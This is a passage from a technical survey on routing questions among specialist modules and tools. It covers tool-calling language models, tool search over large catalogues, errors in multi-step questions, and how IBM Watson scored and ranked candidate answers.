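Di Marino and colleagues tested the complete system on only 100 questions. They compared its replies with the forum replies using ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words that runs from 0 to 1. The system scored 0.301 with the top-three rule, and the best of three general models scored 0.255. This is weak evidence of better medical advice, because the specialists were trained on replies from the same forums, which would help them match the wording even if their content was no more accurate.

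### Questions that fit no module

TWEAC always ranks some module first, and MedRouter always calls at least one specialist. If the only modules were a route planner and a calculator, either kind of router would still choose one of them for a question about how to console a friend who has lost a job. A developer could add a cut-off to TWEAC and treat a question as unanswerable if every head scored below it. But TWEAC's negative examples all come from other modules, so its heads are never trained on questions outside the whole system.

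A question's wording can suggest the wrong module. In *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers*, Kondapalli, Ng and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to choose among 11 search modules, covering fields such as genomics, patents and law as well as the general web. The model first learned from 56,000 queries labelled by subject. Training continued on 11,000 queries, with a reward that depended partly on how relevant and trustworthy the retrieved results were. For a query about the structure of a particular protein, two general language models chose the genomics module, apparently because of the word "protein". The trained router chose the module for academic papers, which is more likely to contain work on protein structure.

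On queries that the router redirected from a specialised module to a more general one, its results had an NDCG score of 0.918 out of 1, against 0.539 and 0.490 for the two language models. These scores are a poor guide to how useful the results were, because Kondapalli and colleagues compared the order of each list with the best possible order of the same results. Ten equally weak results would therefore score 1. The researchers also gave no NDCG score for the router before the second stage of training, so it is hard to tell how much the feedback from retrieval contributed.

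A router can also explicitly decline a question. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TCAndon-Router*, built such a router for Tencent's cloud-computing business. It is a 4-billion-parameter language model that reads the user's question and a written description of every module, so developers can add a module without collecting examples. It writes a short reason for its choice, then names up to three modules, or answers "oos" (out of scope) if none can reasonably handle the question.

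The router still had to learn from labelled questions. After ordinary training on these, Zhao and colleagues rewarded it for both the share of its chosen modules that were right and the share of the right modules that it chose, with a penalty for choosing too many. If only the network module was right and the router chose the network and storage modules, it would get half marks on the first measure, full marks on the second, and a deduction for the extra module. It chose 1.37 modules per question on average.

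On four public datasets, where each category of request stood for a module, the router chose the right module between 91.3% and 96.7% of the time. It beat much larger general models on three of them. Its largest lead was on conversations with several turns, where it scored 91.6% and the best general model scored 79.7%. On the fourth dataset, which has 150 categories, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94.2% and the router 91.3%. On questions from Tencent's own customers, where several modules could be right, the router had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 94.0 out of 100, and the best general model had 93.0.

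Zhao and colleagues did not report how often the router was right to answer "oos", or how often it turned away questions that a module could have handled. Their examples of errors suggest that unfamiliar technical terms are one risk. When a user asked about changing the configuration of CKafka, a message-queue service, the router sent the question to the module for RocketMQ, another such service, and gave a plausible reason. They also found that vague or incomplete module descriptions could cause routing errors, so developers who no longer have to collect examples must write the descriptions more carefully.

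## Language models as routers over many tools and many steps

The Tencent router reads a description of every module, but it still needed training on labelled questions. A general language model can route without that training. Developers give it a list of modules, which most of this research calls tools, and the model picks one by writing a call to it. It can then read the result and write another call, which lets it handle questions that need several tools in turn.

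### From question to call to answer

Suppose the person in Leeds asks, "If I drive to Bristol at eight tomorrow, will it be raining when I get there?" Ordinary software puts the name, description and schema of every tool into the model's input, followed by the question. The model and the software then take turns:

1. The model writes a call to the route planner, with Leeds, Bristol and 8:00 as the arguments.
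2. The software runs the planner and adds its result, 3 hours 50 minutes, to the model's input.
3. The model works out an arrival time of 11:50 and writes a call to the weather forecaster for Bristol at that time.
4. The software runs the forecaster and adds "light rain" to the input.
5. The model writes an answer instead of a call, and the loop ends.

The language model chooses a tool by writing its name, just as it generates any other text, so no separate classifier is needed to score the tools. The model also fills in the tool's arguments and selects the answer to give the user, so it is both router and answer selector. If it misinterprets the question, it can get the tool, the arguments and the answer wrong.

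In *ToolOrchestra*, which runs this loop for up to 50 turns, some of the tools are themselves language models. Another model writes their descriptions after reading their attempts at ten sample tasks. Models that had not been trained as routers relied heavily on one other model. GPT-5 sent 66% of its calls to GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from the same family, while Qwen3-8B, a small open model, sent 73% of its calls to GPT-5, the strongest model on the list. *ToolOrchestra* also trains a small router with rewards for correct answers, low cost, speed and following the user's preferences. This router sent 33% of its calls to each of the two GPT-5 models and most of the rest to a mid-sized model.

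A system with very few tools may not need a language model for routing. *Dynamic Multi-Agent Orchestration and Retrieval for Multi-Source Question-Answer Systems* (Seabra, Cavalcante and colleagues, 2024) describes a router for questions about contracts that uses rules, such as matching patterns of words. It sends questions about clauses to a document reader and questions about dates or sums of money to a database. Such a router is predictable and needs little computation, but its designers have to foresee how users will phrase their questions.

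Two papers from 2023 are the usual starting points for the language-model approach. *Toolformer*, by Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, trained a model to insert tool calls into its own text, using examples the model had largely generated itself. *ToolLLM*, by Qin and colleagues, used a much larger catalogue, with over 16,000 collections of tools in its ToolBench dataset. *ToolWeaver* (2026) counts 46,985 separate tools in those collections.

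### Long lists of tools

A model can call only the tools described in its input, and long lists of descriptions soon fill it. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (Partee, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) comes from Arcade, a company that runs tools for AI systems. It notes that connecting a model to five common services, including GitHub and Slack, adds 58 tools. Their descriptions take up about 55,000 tokens (the word pieces a model reads) before the user types anything, and the software resends them every turn. Describing all of the roughly 8,200 tools in Arcade's own catalogue would take 1.76 million tokens, more than any model in the company's tests could accept.

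Models also make worse choices from longer lists, even when the lists fit. *HumanMCP* (2026) tested small, inexpensive models with 10, 50 and 100 tools. Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the right tool 98.4% of the time when choosing from 10 and 88.2% when choosing from 100, and the other models' accuracy fell by about as much. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which accuracy fell as catalogues grew or included more tools with similar meanings.

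How similar the tools are may matter more than how many there are. In *EarthVerse* (2026), a test of scientific work on Earth systems, a model scored 9.8 points lower and used 19% more tokens with 170 tools than with six general ones, such as file search and a Python interpreter. But the score did not fall steadily as tools were added, which suggests that their number was not the only cause. The additional tools could do nearly the same analysis in different ways, with different assumptions about units or averages, and the model could mix their results as if they were comparable.

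Some comparisons can't isolate the effect of giving a model more tools. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), which tests models that operate a computer, accuracy dropped sharply when more tools were available, but the tasks with more tools were also harder.

### Searching the catalogue first

The usual remedy is to keep most descriptions out of the input and let the model search for them. In one design from *Dynamic ReAct* (2025), the model starts with two tools, one for searching the catalogue and one for loading what it finds. It writes one or more short queries, and the search collects 20 candidates for each. The software removes duplicates and keeps at most five tools from any one application. The model reads this shortlist and usually loads fewer than five tools, which adds their descriptions to its input. This resembles Alexa's two stages, a fast search followed by a slower, better-informed choice.

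*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) compared listing tools with searching for them, using the same model, Qwen3.8-27B, for both. The tasks needed some of 42 tools in a simulated company, and Rai enlarged the catalogue with real but irrelevant tools. In the search condition, the model also wrote a short program to call the tools it found, instead of calling them one at a time.

| Tools in catalogue | All descriptions listed: tasks completed | Tokens per task | Search, then a program: tasks completed | Tokens per task |
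|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 9 of 10 | 16,076 | 10 of 10 | 4,112 |
| 200 | 8 of 10 | 148,047 | 10 of 10 | 7,766 |
| 2,000 | 0 of 10 | input too long | 9 of 10 | 11,942 |

Ten tasks are too few to compare success rates of 80% and 100%, but the difference in tokens is very large. Part of that difference comes from the programs, which keep intermediate results out of the model's input, so the table doesn't show what search alone would save.

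Searching has a drawback too, because each search takes an extra turn. On short questions with catalogues of 8 to 37 tools, Partee and colleagues found that their search system increased input by a median of 22%. They estimate that search breaks even at about 25 to 28 tools, so the example system with thirty-five modules would gain little from it.

### How well search finds the right tools

*Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark called ToolRet to test the search step alone. ToolRet combines more than 30 earlier datasets into 7,615 queries and 43,215 tools. Its strictest measure is completeness at 10, the share of queries for which every needed tool is among the first ten results. The best sentence encoder reached 32.1%, averaged over three types of tool, and a slower model that reordered the results raised the best score only to 34.1%.

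One reason is that people describe what they want in different words than developers use to describe tools. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in wording between queries and tool descriptions was 0.06, compared with 0.11 to 0.34 between questions and documents in ordinary search tests. When Shi and colleagues added to each query an instruction about the sort of tool to look for, the best completeness rose to 48.9%. That figure is probably too high, because the language model that wrote the instructions was prompted to match them to the right tools.

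Poor search also caused the model using the results to complete fewer tasks. On one part of ToolBench, GPT-3.5 completed 62.0% of tasks when given the tools the dataset's makers chose for each task, and 50.6% when given tools found by a search.

ToolRet's scores somewhat understate how well search works because the benchmark rejects some suitable tools, the same problem that affected the forum tests of TWEAC. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*, give the example of a request for historical events on a certain date. Five tools could answer it, but the benchmark accepted only one. They used language models to look for equivalent tools and found at least one for 67.9% of the steps in the queries. For one of the stronger encoders, accepting the equivalents raised completeness from 66.2% to 69.0% for code functions, from 31.9% to 37.1% for web services, and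 from 41.9% to 49.9% for other applications. Even then, search missed at least one needed tool for most queries about web services.

Newer systems do better on ToolRet. Partee and colleagues reported that Arcade's product reached 45.2% completeness over all queries, compared with 28.8% for BM25 in the same test. The product combines word matching, a sentence encoder and a reordering model. Arcade was testing its own product, but on a public benchmark.

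The right tools are harder to find in larger catalogues. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), the F1 score of a standard search method fell from 0.496 with 4,000 tools to 0.415 with 8,000. A model that learned to select tools by trial and reward fell less, from 0.690 to 0.643. In Rai's development runs, a single search found 65% of the needed tools in a catalogue of 200 and 44% in a catalogue of 2,000.

Yet the model in Rai's table completed nine of ten tasks with 2,000 tools. After seeing the first results, it could search again with more specific queries. Repeated searching also worked fairly well in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), where the strongest models used simple keyword search to find 87% to 88% of the expected tools in a set of 511.

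However, the model's queries have to cover every part of the task. Partee and colleagues ran 327 sessions of office work that needed several tools, and the first search returned every required tool in 304 of them. The search covered only 100 tools, so this 93% success rate is little evidence of how well it would work on a catalogue of 8,200. The first search missed 24 required calls, mostly because the model's queries left out part of the task. Only one miss was a ranking error.

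*Lomekwi* (2026) found that mid-sized models often gave up searching for tools and attempted tasks they couldn't do without them. In the same study, small models searched because they had to, and large ones searched as a precaution.

### Questions that need several tools

A search that usually finds the right tool for a query that needs one may rarely find all the tools for a query that needs four. Zhang (2026) divided ToolRet's queries by the number of tools they need in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*. Each search covered only the query's own dataset, so the scores are higher than in the original test. The table shows completeness at 10, in percent.

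| Search method | One tool | Two | Three | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General sentence encoder | 67.2 | 42.6 | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Encoder trained on tool queries | 64.2 | 52.5 | 23.4 | 12.9 |
| Language model splits the query, then the general encoder searches | 66.4 | 45.0 | 23.3 | 16.9 |

If the general encoder found each tool independently with a probability of 67.2%, it would find both of two tools 45% of the time and all of three 30% of the time. The actual result for two tools is close to 45%, but the result for three is far below 30%, so the individual tools in longer queries must be harder to find. Splitting the query helps with longer queries but makes little difference when one tool is enough. *Plan or Retrieve First?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for catalogues of 1,000 to 47,000 tools. Searching before planning found more of the right tools when a request needed only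 one, while planning first found more when it needed several.

The tools a search misses are often ones the user never mentioned. A user who asks a system to edit a record in a project tracker needs one tool to edit the record and another to find its identifier. Among 1,181 of Arcade's own tools, 504 need an identifier that only an earlier call can supply.

Zhang tested this on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps in which the test queries need between 2 and 12 tools. Nine search methods each returned up to 16 tools, and only two found every tool needed for more than 10% of the queries. COLT did so for 32.8% after training on 90 labelled queries. AnyTool, in which language models explore the catalogue app by app, did so for 30.1%, but took about 31 model calls and five minutes per query. In 162 of AnyTool's 241 incomplete sets, the main fault was that it found the tool the user asked for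 but missed another that supplied that tool's inputs.

The agent nearly always failed when its set of tools was incomplete. With COLT's 16 tools, it succeeded on all 21 tasks that had a complete set and on 2 of the 39 that did not. Those 39 tasks might have been harder, so Zhang also gave the agent the correct tools for them. It then succeeded on 26, so missing tools caused most of the failures.

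### A nested clue from *Jeopardy!*

A system with the right tools still has to use them in a suitable order and carry results from one to the next. IBM's researchers met this problem when they prepared Watson for *Jeopardy!*. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) includes a clue whose answer is the northernmost of the four countries with which the US had no diplomatic relations.

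The clue has one question inside another. The system first has to find the four countries that had no diplomatic relations with the United States at the time, which were Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea. It can then replace the inner question with these names to get "Of Bhutan, Cuba, Iran, and North Korea, the one that's farthest north," and answer North Korea.

In a composite system, a database of foreign relations could answer the inner question and a geography module the outer one. The first module has to return the whole list. If it returned only its best answer, as many question-answering programs do, it might offer Cuba and leave the geography module nothing to compare. The system also has to keep the condition "farthest north", which the first module does not use, and pass it to the geography module with the names. The names must refer to the same countries in both modules, even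 if one database writes "North Korea" and the other "Democratic People's Republic of Korea". The system may also have to pass on a date, since the United States restored relations with Cuba in 2015.

The effect of an omission from the list depends on which country is missing. If the database leaves out Cuba, the final answer is still North Korea. If it leaves out North Korea, the geography module correctly compares the other three and returns Iran, a wrong answer that looks normal. The clue specifies four countries, so a system can detect either omission by counting the list.

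A model that writes a program to chain several tools has to know, before it runs the program, whether each tool will return a list or a single record and what the fields are called. Rai tested how much this information matters by adding it to the tool descriptions as short notes and running three models on 119 tasks with and without the notes. Without them, Gemma-4-26B's success rate fell from 89.1% to 66.4% and Nemotron-3-Nano's from 55.5% to 16.0%. The success rate of Qwen3.8-27B, the strongest of the three, fell only from 99.2% to 97.5%.

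Some compound clues have parts that can be solved independently instead of being nested. Ferrucci and colleagues also discuss a clue whose answer is an old word for a naughty child that can also mean a rogue. The system can look up both descriptions at the same time, because neither search depends on the other's result, and then choose a word that fits both, "rapscallion".

A language model can also fail to combine facts that it knows. *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press et al., 2022) defines the compositionality gap as the share of compound questions that a model gets wrong, among those whose parts it answers correctly. For example, a model might be able to name the four countries and know which was farthest north, but still answer the full clue with "Iran". The gap did not shrink with size in the GPT-3 models of the time, because their knowledge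 of single facts improved faster than their ability to combine them.

Later models still score lower on compound questions than on single-fact ones when they work from memory. In *Talk to Right Specialists* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), Qwen-Plus, a model from December 2024, answered 74.6% of single-fact questions correctly and between 33.9% and 54.6% on three sets of compound questions. These results don't measure the compositionality gap, because nobody checked whether the model knew the separate facts. By 2026 some models could chain lookups very reliably under favourable conditions. Rai's tasks included such chains, and Qwen3.8-27B completed nearly all of them, although the test used a simulated company with 42 tools.

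### Routing again after each answer

Wu and colleagues studied compound questions in a system with 64 specialists, each of which searches Wikipedia pages on its own group of subjects and answers from them. They had in mind organisations whose departments can't pool their documents, so the router has to judge what each specialist covers without reading its documents.

Each specialist runs its passages through a sentence encoder, groups similar ones together, and sends the router only the average encoding of each group. The number of groups is the square root of the number of passages, so a specialist with 2,500 passages would send 50 averages. When a question arrives, the router finds the averages most similar to it (five in the main version) and calls the specialists they belong to.

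An average can hide a good match. If a passage has a similarity of *k* to the question, and all the passages in its group have similarities of at least *s* to one another, Wu and colleagues prove that:

*similarity of the best average ≥ ks − √((1 − k²)(1 − s²))*

When *k* and *s* are both 0.9, the bound is 0.62. A specialist with an excellent passage could therefore lose its place to several others with only fair averages of 0.7, unless its groups are tighter.

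After the specialists reply, a language model classifies the question as fully answered, partly answered or unanswered. A full answer goes to the user. If the answer is partial, the system rewrites the question to include the information found so far and routes the new version. For the diplomatic clue, the first round might call a specialist in politics, and the second might send a question about the four named countries to a specialist in geography. If no specialist can contribute, the search ends and the system uses a fallback model.

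The table gives accuracy with Qwen-Plus as the language model throughout. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Method | Single-fact questions | HotpotQA (compound) | 2WikiMultiHopQA (compound) | MuSiQue (compound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 74.6 | 54.6 | 37.3 | 33.9 |
| Routing by written descriptions | 73.9 | 73.2 | 60.1 | 39.9 |
| Iterative routing by averages | 80.1 | 75.6 | 65.8 | 41.2 |
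| Perfect routing at every round | 83.0 | 81.0 | 76.3 | 47.6 |
| One system with all the documents | 82.6 | 76.6 | 75.9 | 46.4 |

The new router beat routing by written descriptions on all four sets, probably because a short description can't cover everything in a varied collection. It fell short of perfect routing by 3 points on single-fact questions and by 5 to 11 on compound ones, where it had more chances to choose badly.

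A single system with all the documents also did better than the router on every set, so the main reason to divide these documents among specialists is that an organisation cannot combine them. But Wu and colleagues found that division helped on a collection of news articles, where six specialists organised by subject scored 88.8% and one combined system scored 81.8%. Dividing the same articles among 49 specialists by news outlet gave 84.8%, because one outlet covers many subjects and its name is a poor guide to which questions it can answer.

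The study also tested calling all 64 specialist modules. On single-fact questions, this gave 67.8% accuracy and took 73 seconds, while perfect routing gave 83.0% and took 13 seconds. Irrelevant replies degraded the output of the model that combined them, so calling every module was worse than using the language model alone without any documents.

### How errors accumulate

When every step depends on the one before, the chances of success multiply. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, given that the earlier ones did, then:

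*chance that all steps succeed = pⁿ*

If each step succeeds 95% of the time, all four steps of a four-step task succeed 81% of the time, and all ten steps of a ten-step task 60%. The 95% figure may be too high for hard questions, because each step requires choosing a tool and filling in its arguments. With the earlier example figures of 94% for the choice and 79% for the arguments, one step succeeds 74% of the time and four steps 30%.

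The calculation assumes that no later step repairs an earlier mistake. If the system corrects a share *r* of its errors before they affect later steps, the success rate of each step rises from *p* to *p + (1 − p)r*. Correcting 60% of errors would raise a 95% success rate per step to 98%, so a four-step task would succeed 92% of the time and a ten-step task 82%. A check that also rejects correct results would reduce this gain.

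Errors that stop a tool from running are the easiest to repair. In *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026), which uses a catalogue of 1,897 tools, an agent whose call fails because a required input is missing can search for a tool that supplies it and try again. If a database returns three countries instead of four, the call still runs, so the system has to compare the result with the question to notice the mistake.

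How well a system does this seems to depend on the model that does the checking. Wu and colleagues' system reached 45.7% accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA with a weaker model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, in every role. Using Qwen-Plus for the central roles and keeping LLaMA-3.1-8B for the specialists raised accuracy to 62.1%, close to the 65.8% with Qwen-Plus in every role. The central model also rewrites questions and combines the answers, so better checking may account for only part of the gain.

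Taking fewer steps also limits the damage. When a model writes one program that finds a customer, lists the invoices and adds them up, the computer passes the results along exactly, so the model doesn't have to read and copy each one. In Rai's main test, with 42 tools, writing one program raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 85.7% to 99.2% and Nemotron's from 36.1% to 55.5%. Gemma's rise from 86.6% to 89.1% was too small to distinguish from chance.

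Repairs also need a limit. In one of Rai's designs, a small model chose a few tools in advance, and the main model could request more. With 2,000 tools, the small model often missed one, and the main model kept requesting more. Each request added more long descriptions to its input, and some tasks reached 23 calls and 900,000 tokens. Only 4 of 10 tasks succeeded, and the average time was 223 seconds. Rai then had the model search the whole catalogue again first and limited it to two requests for more tools after that. After this change, 9 of the 10 tasks succeeded, in an average of 16 seconds.

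## Selecting an answer by weighing evidence: IBM's Watson

A language model that calls one tool at a time has to choose well at every step. IBM's Watson, a full working system, avoided most of these choices by running many programs on every question, collecting hundreds of possible answers and selecting among them at the end.

Watson doesn't exactly match the 2012 proposal, in which Vaniver imagined narrow programs that each answer certain kinds of question. A few of Watson's programs did this, but most only judged answers that other programs had found. Each of these used one kind of evidence, such as dates or geography.

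### What the quiz required

A *Jeopardy!* clue is a statement describing something that the contestants have to name. The first of three contestants to press a buzzer gets to answer, and a wrong answer costs as much money as a right one earns. Ferrucci and colleagues judged that to match human champions, a machine would have to answer about 70% of clues, in about three seconds each, with over 80% precision (the percentage of attempted clues it gets right). Watson could not search the web during a game, so its answers had to come from stored texts and databases.

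IBM already had a question-answering system called PIQUANT, which four people had worked on for six years. It ranked among the top three to five systems at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which tests such systems on a shared set of questions, and it answered about 33% of them correctly. The researchers spent four weeks adapting it to *Jeopardy!* and tried it on 500 clues, of which it got 13% right. Even on the 5% of clues where it was most confident, it was right only 47% of the time.

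They also compared two simpler systems, one that searched text and one that looked up names from the clue in a database. When both had to answer every clue, the text system got more right, but its confidence scores hardly separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The database system's confidence scores were more reliable when it could match the names in a clue, but it could do so for only a few clues. These complementary strengths were a reason to combine the two systems.

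The team first spent many months programming methods from published research and fitting them into a standard sequence of question analysis, search and answer selection, but the system improved little. In late 2007 they adopted a new design, DeepQA, in which every component scores the possible answers and a trained program combines the scores, so no single component commits the system to an answer.

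### From a clue to several hundred candidates

Ferrucci and colleagues discuss the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974." Watson first analysed a clue's grammar with several programs at once and marked the names and dates. It also looked for the focus, the part that the answer can replace to make a complete statement. In this clue, the focus is "He".

Watson then looked for a word in the clue that gives the type of answer, such as "country" or "maneuver", though sometimes this was a word like "he", which indicates only that the answer is male. Other programs identified clues that needed special treatment, such as puzzles, and looked for relations that a database might contain. For example, Watson could extract the relation "borders Florida to the north" from a clue about the states across Florida's northern border. But it could look up the answer directly this way for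 fewer than 2% of clues, so it depended mainly on searching text.

The search stage used several search engines with different methods to find whole documents and short passages in encyclopedias, dictionaries, news reports and literary works. The team had supplemented these sources in advance with related text from the web. Watson took the titles of the documents and the names mentioned in the passages as candidate answers. For a few types of answer, such as countries and US presidents, it could also take candidates from a fixed list.

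This produced several hundred candidates, nearly all of them wrong. The researchers accepted so many because later stages could remove wrong candidates but could not add a missing right answer. They tuned the search until the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of questions. This coverage limited Watson's accuracy to at most about 85%.

To reduce the work, a light filter then applied a few quick tests, such as whether a candidate was likely to be the right type of thing. About 100 passed. The others went straight to the final ranking without the slower tests, so a strong candidate that failed the filter still had a small chance of being chosen.

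### More than 50 ways to score an answer

Watson searched again for each candidate that passed the filter, this time requiring the candidate's name to appear with the words of the clue. For "Nixon", this search found the passage "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 programs, called scorers, then rated how well the evidence supported each candidate.

Three of the scorers show why one test was not enough. The first counted the words that the clue and the passage shared, giving rare words more weight. The second measured the longest similar word sequences, such as the date. These two scorers gave "Ford" and "Nixon" nearly the same score, because both names appear in the same passage. The third compared diagrams of the two sentences that show who did what to whom. The correct answer to the clue is the person who received the pardon, and in the passage that person is Nixon, so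 this scorer rated "Nixon" higher than "Ford".

Other scorers used facts about the candidates. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes. A scorer that compared dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. If the answer had to be an Asian city, a geographical scorer would support Beijing over Sydney.

In the pardon example, a third scorer separated candidates that two others could not. Scores can also favour different candidates, as they did for a clue asking which country shares Chile's longest land border. Simple search scores favoured Bolivia, because the news often reported on its border dispute with Chile. Argentina, the right answer, scored better on location, on the text of the supporting passages and on the reliability of the sources. Watson ranked Argentina first, which required a way to weight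 each kind of evidence.

### Combining different names for one answer

Watson had to combine candidates that were the same answer in different words before it could weigh the evidence properly. Gondek, Lally and colleagues (2012), in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA*, give the example of a question about a president from Massachusetts. One source might show that "John F. Kennedy" was a president and another that "Jack Kennedy" was from Massachusetts, so neither candidate has all the evidence until the system combines them.

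Watson identified equivalent answers using rules about grammar, names and places, and tables of alternative names from Wikipedia. Whether two names are equivalent can depend on the question. Murdock and Tesauro's *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson* gives the example of "Lincoln" and "Abraham Lincoln", which are the same answer to a question about the sixteenth US president but not to one about Ford cars.

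After merging two candidate answers, Watson had to choose which wording to show. For example, if the right answer was John F. Kennedy and Watson wrongly merged "J.F.K." with "John F. Kennedy International Airport", showing the airport would make its answer wrong even though it had found the right one. Watson therefore ranked the candidates once before merging them, and normally kept the higher-ranked wording.

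Watson also merged general answers with more specific ones. In a practice game, a clue asked what the Lady of the Lake gave to King Arthur. Watson answered "sword", and the host asked for something more specific. Watson had merged "sword" with "Excalibur" and recorded which was more specific, so it could then answer "Excalibur".

Merging also leaves several values for the same score, because an answer may appear in many passages. For some scorers Watson kept only the best value. For others it used a decaying sum, which sorts the values from highest to lowest and halves the weight each time:

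*decaying sum = p₀ + p₁/2 + p₂/4 + p₃/8 + …*

Suppose one candidate has two good passages that score 0.9 and 0.8, and another has ten poor ones that score 0.2 each. A plain sum gives the first candidate 1.7 and the second 2.0, so the second wins because it has more passages. The decaying sum gives them 1.3 and 0.4. Gondek and colleagues found that the decaying sum worked better than the alternatives for many of the passage scorers.

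### How the ranker learned what each score was worth

The ranker treated every score as a feature, meaning one number in a list that describes a candidate. It multiplied each feature by a weight, added the results and converted the total into a confidence score between 0 and 1:

*E = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ*

*confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᴱ)*

Each *x* is one of the candidate's features, the *β* with the same subscript is its weight, and *β₀* is a constant. Statisticians call this method logistic regression. The table below applies it to the pardon clue, with invented scores and weights and a constant of −4.

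| Feature | Weight | "Nixon" | "Ford" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Similar sequences | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Who did what to whom | 4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Total *E* | | 0.9 | −1.9 |
| Confidence | | 0.71 | 0.13 |

Watson ranked the candidate answers by confidence and offered the top one. It calculated each confidence score separately, so the scores for one question did not have to add up to 1.

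Gondek and colleagues trained the weights on about 25,000 old clues with known answers, which produced 5.7 million question-candidate pairs. Each pair had 550 features and a label that marked the candidate as right or wrong. Training adjusted the weights to best separate the right candidates from the wrong ones. In the main stages, wrong candidates outnumbered right ones by about 94 to 1, so the researchers made each wrong candidate count half as much as a right one.

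The team tried neural networks, decision trees and several other methods, but logistic regression consistently did better. It also needed little adjustment by hand, which helped because they had to retrain the ranker whenever they changed a component.

Because the ranker was trained, Watson's scorers also did not need a common scale. Some returned probabilities, others counts or categories, and the ranker learned from old clues how well each output predicted a correct answer. *Watson's DeepQA Architecture* (Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, 2018) notes that the components could therefore be of any kind, whether hand-written rules or models trained on data.

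The raw scores still left out some useful information. If a clue asks for a country and 90 of 100 candidates are countries, being a country says little about any of them. If only one candidate is a country, it says a lot. Watson therefore added a second version of every feature, which shows how far a candidate stands from the others for the same question:

*standardised score = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation*

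Each candidate answer scores 1 if it is a country and 0 if it is not. When 90 of 100 candidates are countries, each country gets a standardised score of 0.33, but when only one is a country, it gets 9.9.

Watson also had to handle missing scores. For example, a scorer that compares dates can't produce a score when a clue mentions no date. Recording a zero would treat this as evidence against the candidate, so Watson filled in an estimated value and added a feature marking the real score as missing.

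### Different weights for different questions

A score that helps with one class of question may be useless for another. Watson had separately trained sets of weights for puzzles, multiple-choice questions, questions that ask for a date or a number, and clues with no clear focus or answer type. A default set covered everything else. The researchers chose these classes by hand, and a program assigned each clue to one of them.

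This step resembled routing, but it selected a set of weights rather than a module. A misclassified clue kept all its candidate answers and their scores, so the right answer could still rank first.

Rare classes of question have too few examples to train hundreds of weights from scratch. One such class is Final Jeopardy!, the last clue of each game, which is usually harder than the others and covers somewhat different topics. For these clues, Watson first scored the candidate answers with the general weights. It then passed that result, as an additional feature, to a smaller model trained on Final Jeopardy! clues, which had to learn only how far to depart from the general ranking.

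The ranking took seven stages. The first kept the best 100 candidates, and a later one kept the best five and ranked them with weights trained on similarly close contests. Another stage could transfer evidence from one candidate to a related one. Gondek and colleagues give the example of a clue that asks for the country served by Sunan International Airport. Most texts connect the airport with Pyongyang, so the city had stronger evidence than North Korea, the right answer. Watson could transfer Pyongyang's scores to North Korea because North Korea was the right type of answer, Pyongyang was the wrong type, and a database or text source recorded that Pyongyang is in North Korea. The ranker learned how much weight to give the transferred scores.

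Together, these refinements raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points over a single round of logistic regression, and precision at 70% answered by 5.9 points. The treatment of missing scores alone added 2.4 points of accuracy, more than the 1.6 points from the separate question classes and extra stages. Standardising the scores made only a small difference, which may have been due to chance.

### How accurate Watson became

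At the end of 2008, when Watson answered only the 70% of clues on which it was most confident, about 70% of its answers were correct. By 2010, according to Ferrucci and colleagues, this precision had risen to about 85%. At that rate, Watson would answer 700 of 1,000 clues and get 595 right. Winners of past *Jeopardy!* games typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues with 85% to 95% precision, though they could answer only when they buzzed in first.

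The 85% is not directly comparable with PIQUANT's 13%, because PIQUANT had to answer every clue. *Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (Brown, Epstein and colleagues, 2013) provides a fairer comparison. In a test on 3,508 clues it had not seen before, the full Watson system answered every clue and got 71.1% right. Some of the gap reflects effort, since PIQUANT was adapted in only four weeks, while about two dozen researchers worked on Watson for nearly four years.

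Brown and colleagues also measured the scorers' contribution by removing all 50, which left the ranker with only the information from the search stage. Accuracy fell to 50.0%. If the right answer was still among the candidates for about 85% of questions, Watson chose it for 59% of those questions without the scorers and 84% with them. By the same estimate, the full system failed on 15% of all questions because no right answer was among the candidates, and on 14% because it chose the wrong candidate.

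Removing any one scorer never lowered accuracy by as much as one percentage point. Removing all 16 scorers that checked the type of answer lowered it by nearly 5 points, but adding back only the best of them recovered about 3. The scorers overlapped so much that others could make up for one that failed. A system of specialists that each cover a different subject lacks this protection, because if its only route planner fails, no other module can plan the route.

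The overlap also made it hard to tell which scorers were worth having. The team often tested a new one by adding it to a much simpler version of Watson, where many individual components raised accuracy by 2 to 5 points. Before building anything, they estimated how many clues a perfect solution could help. For instance, Watson could not work out that "her" was the focus of a clue about a knight in *Ivanhoe*, because the clue also contained "his". The researchers did not try to fix this problem because they found that it affected very few clues, although it had looked common.

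### From two hours to a few seconds

Running so many programs took a great deal of computing. Ferrucci and colleagues reported that an early version needed two hours to answer one question on a single processor. Brown and colleagues reported that the later system averaged 20 to 30 minutes per question and took nearly two hours on the slowest ones.

Most of this work could run in parallel, because scoring one candidate does not depend on the result for another. The team spread the system across 2,500 processor cores and cut the time to between 3 and 5 seconds. IBM Research (2010) described a version with 90 servers and 2,880 cores that took about 2 seconds.

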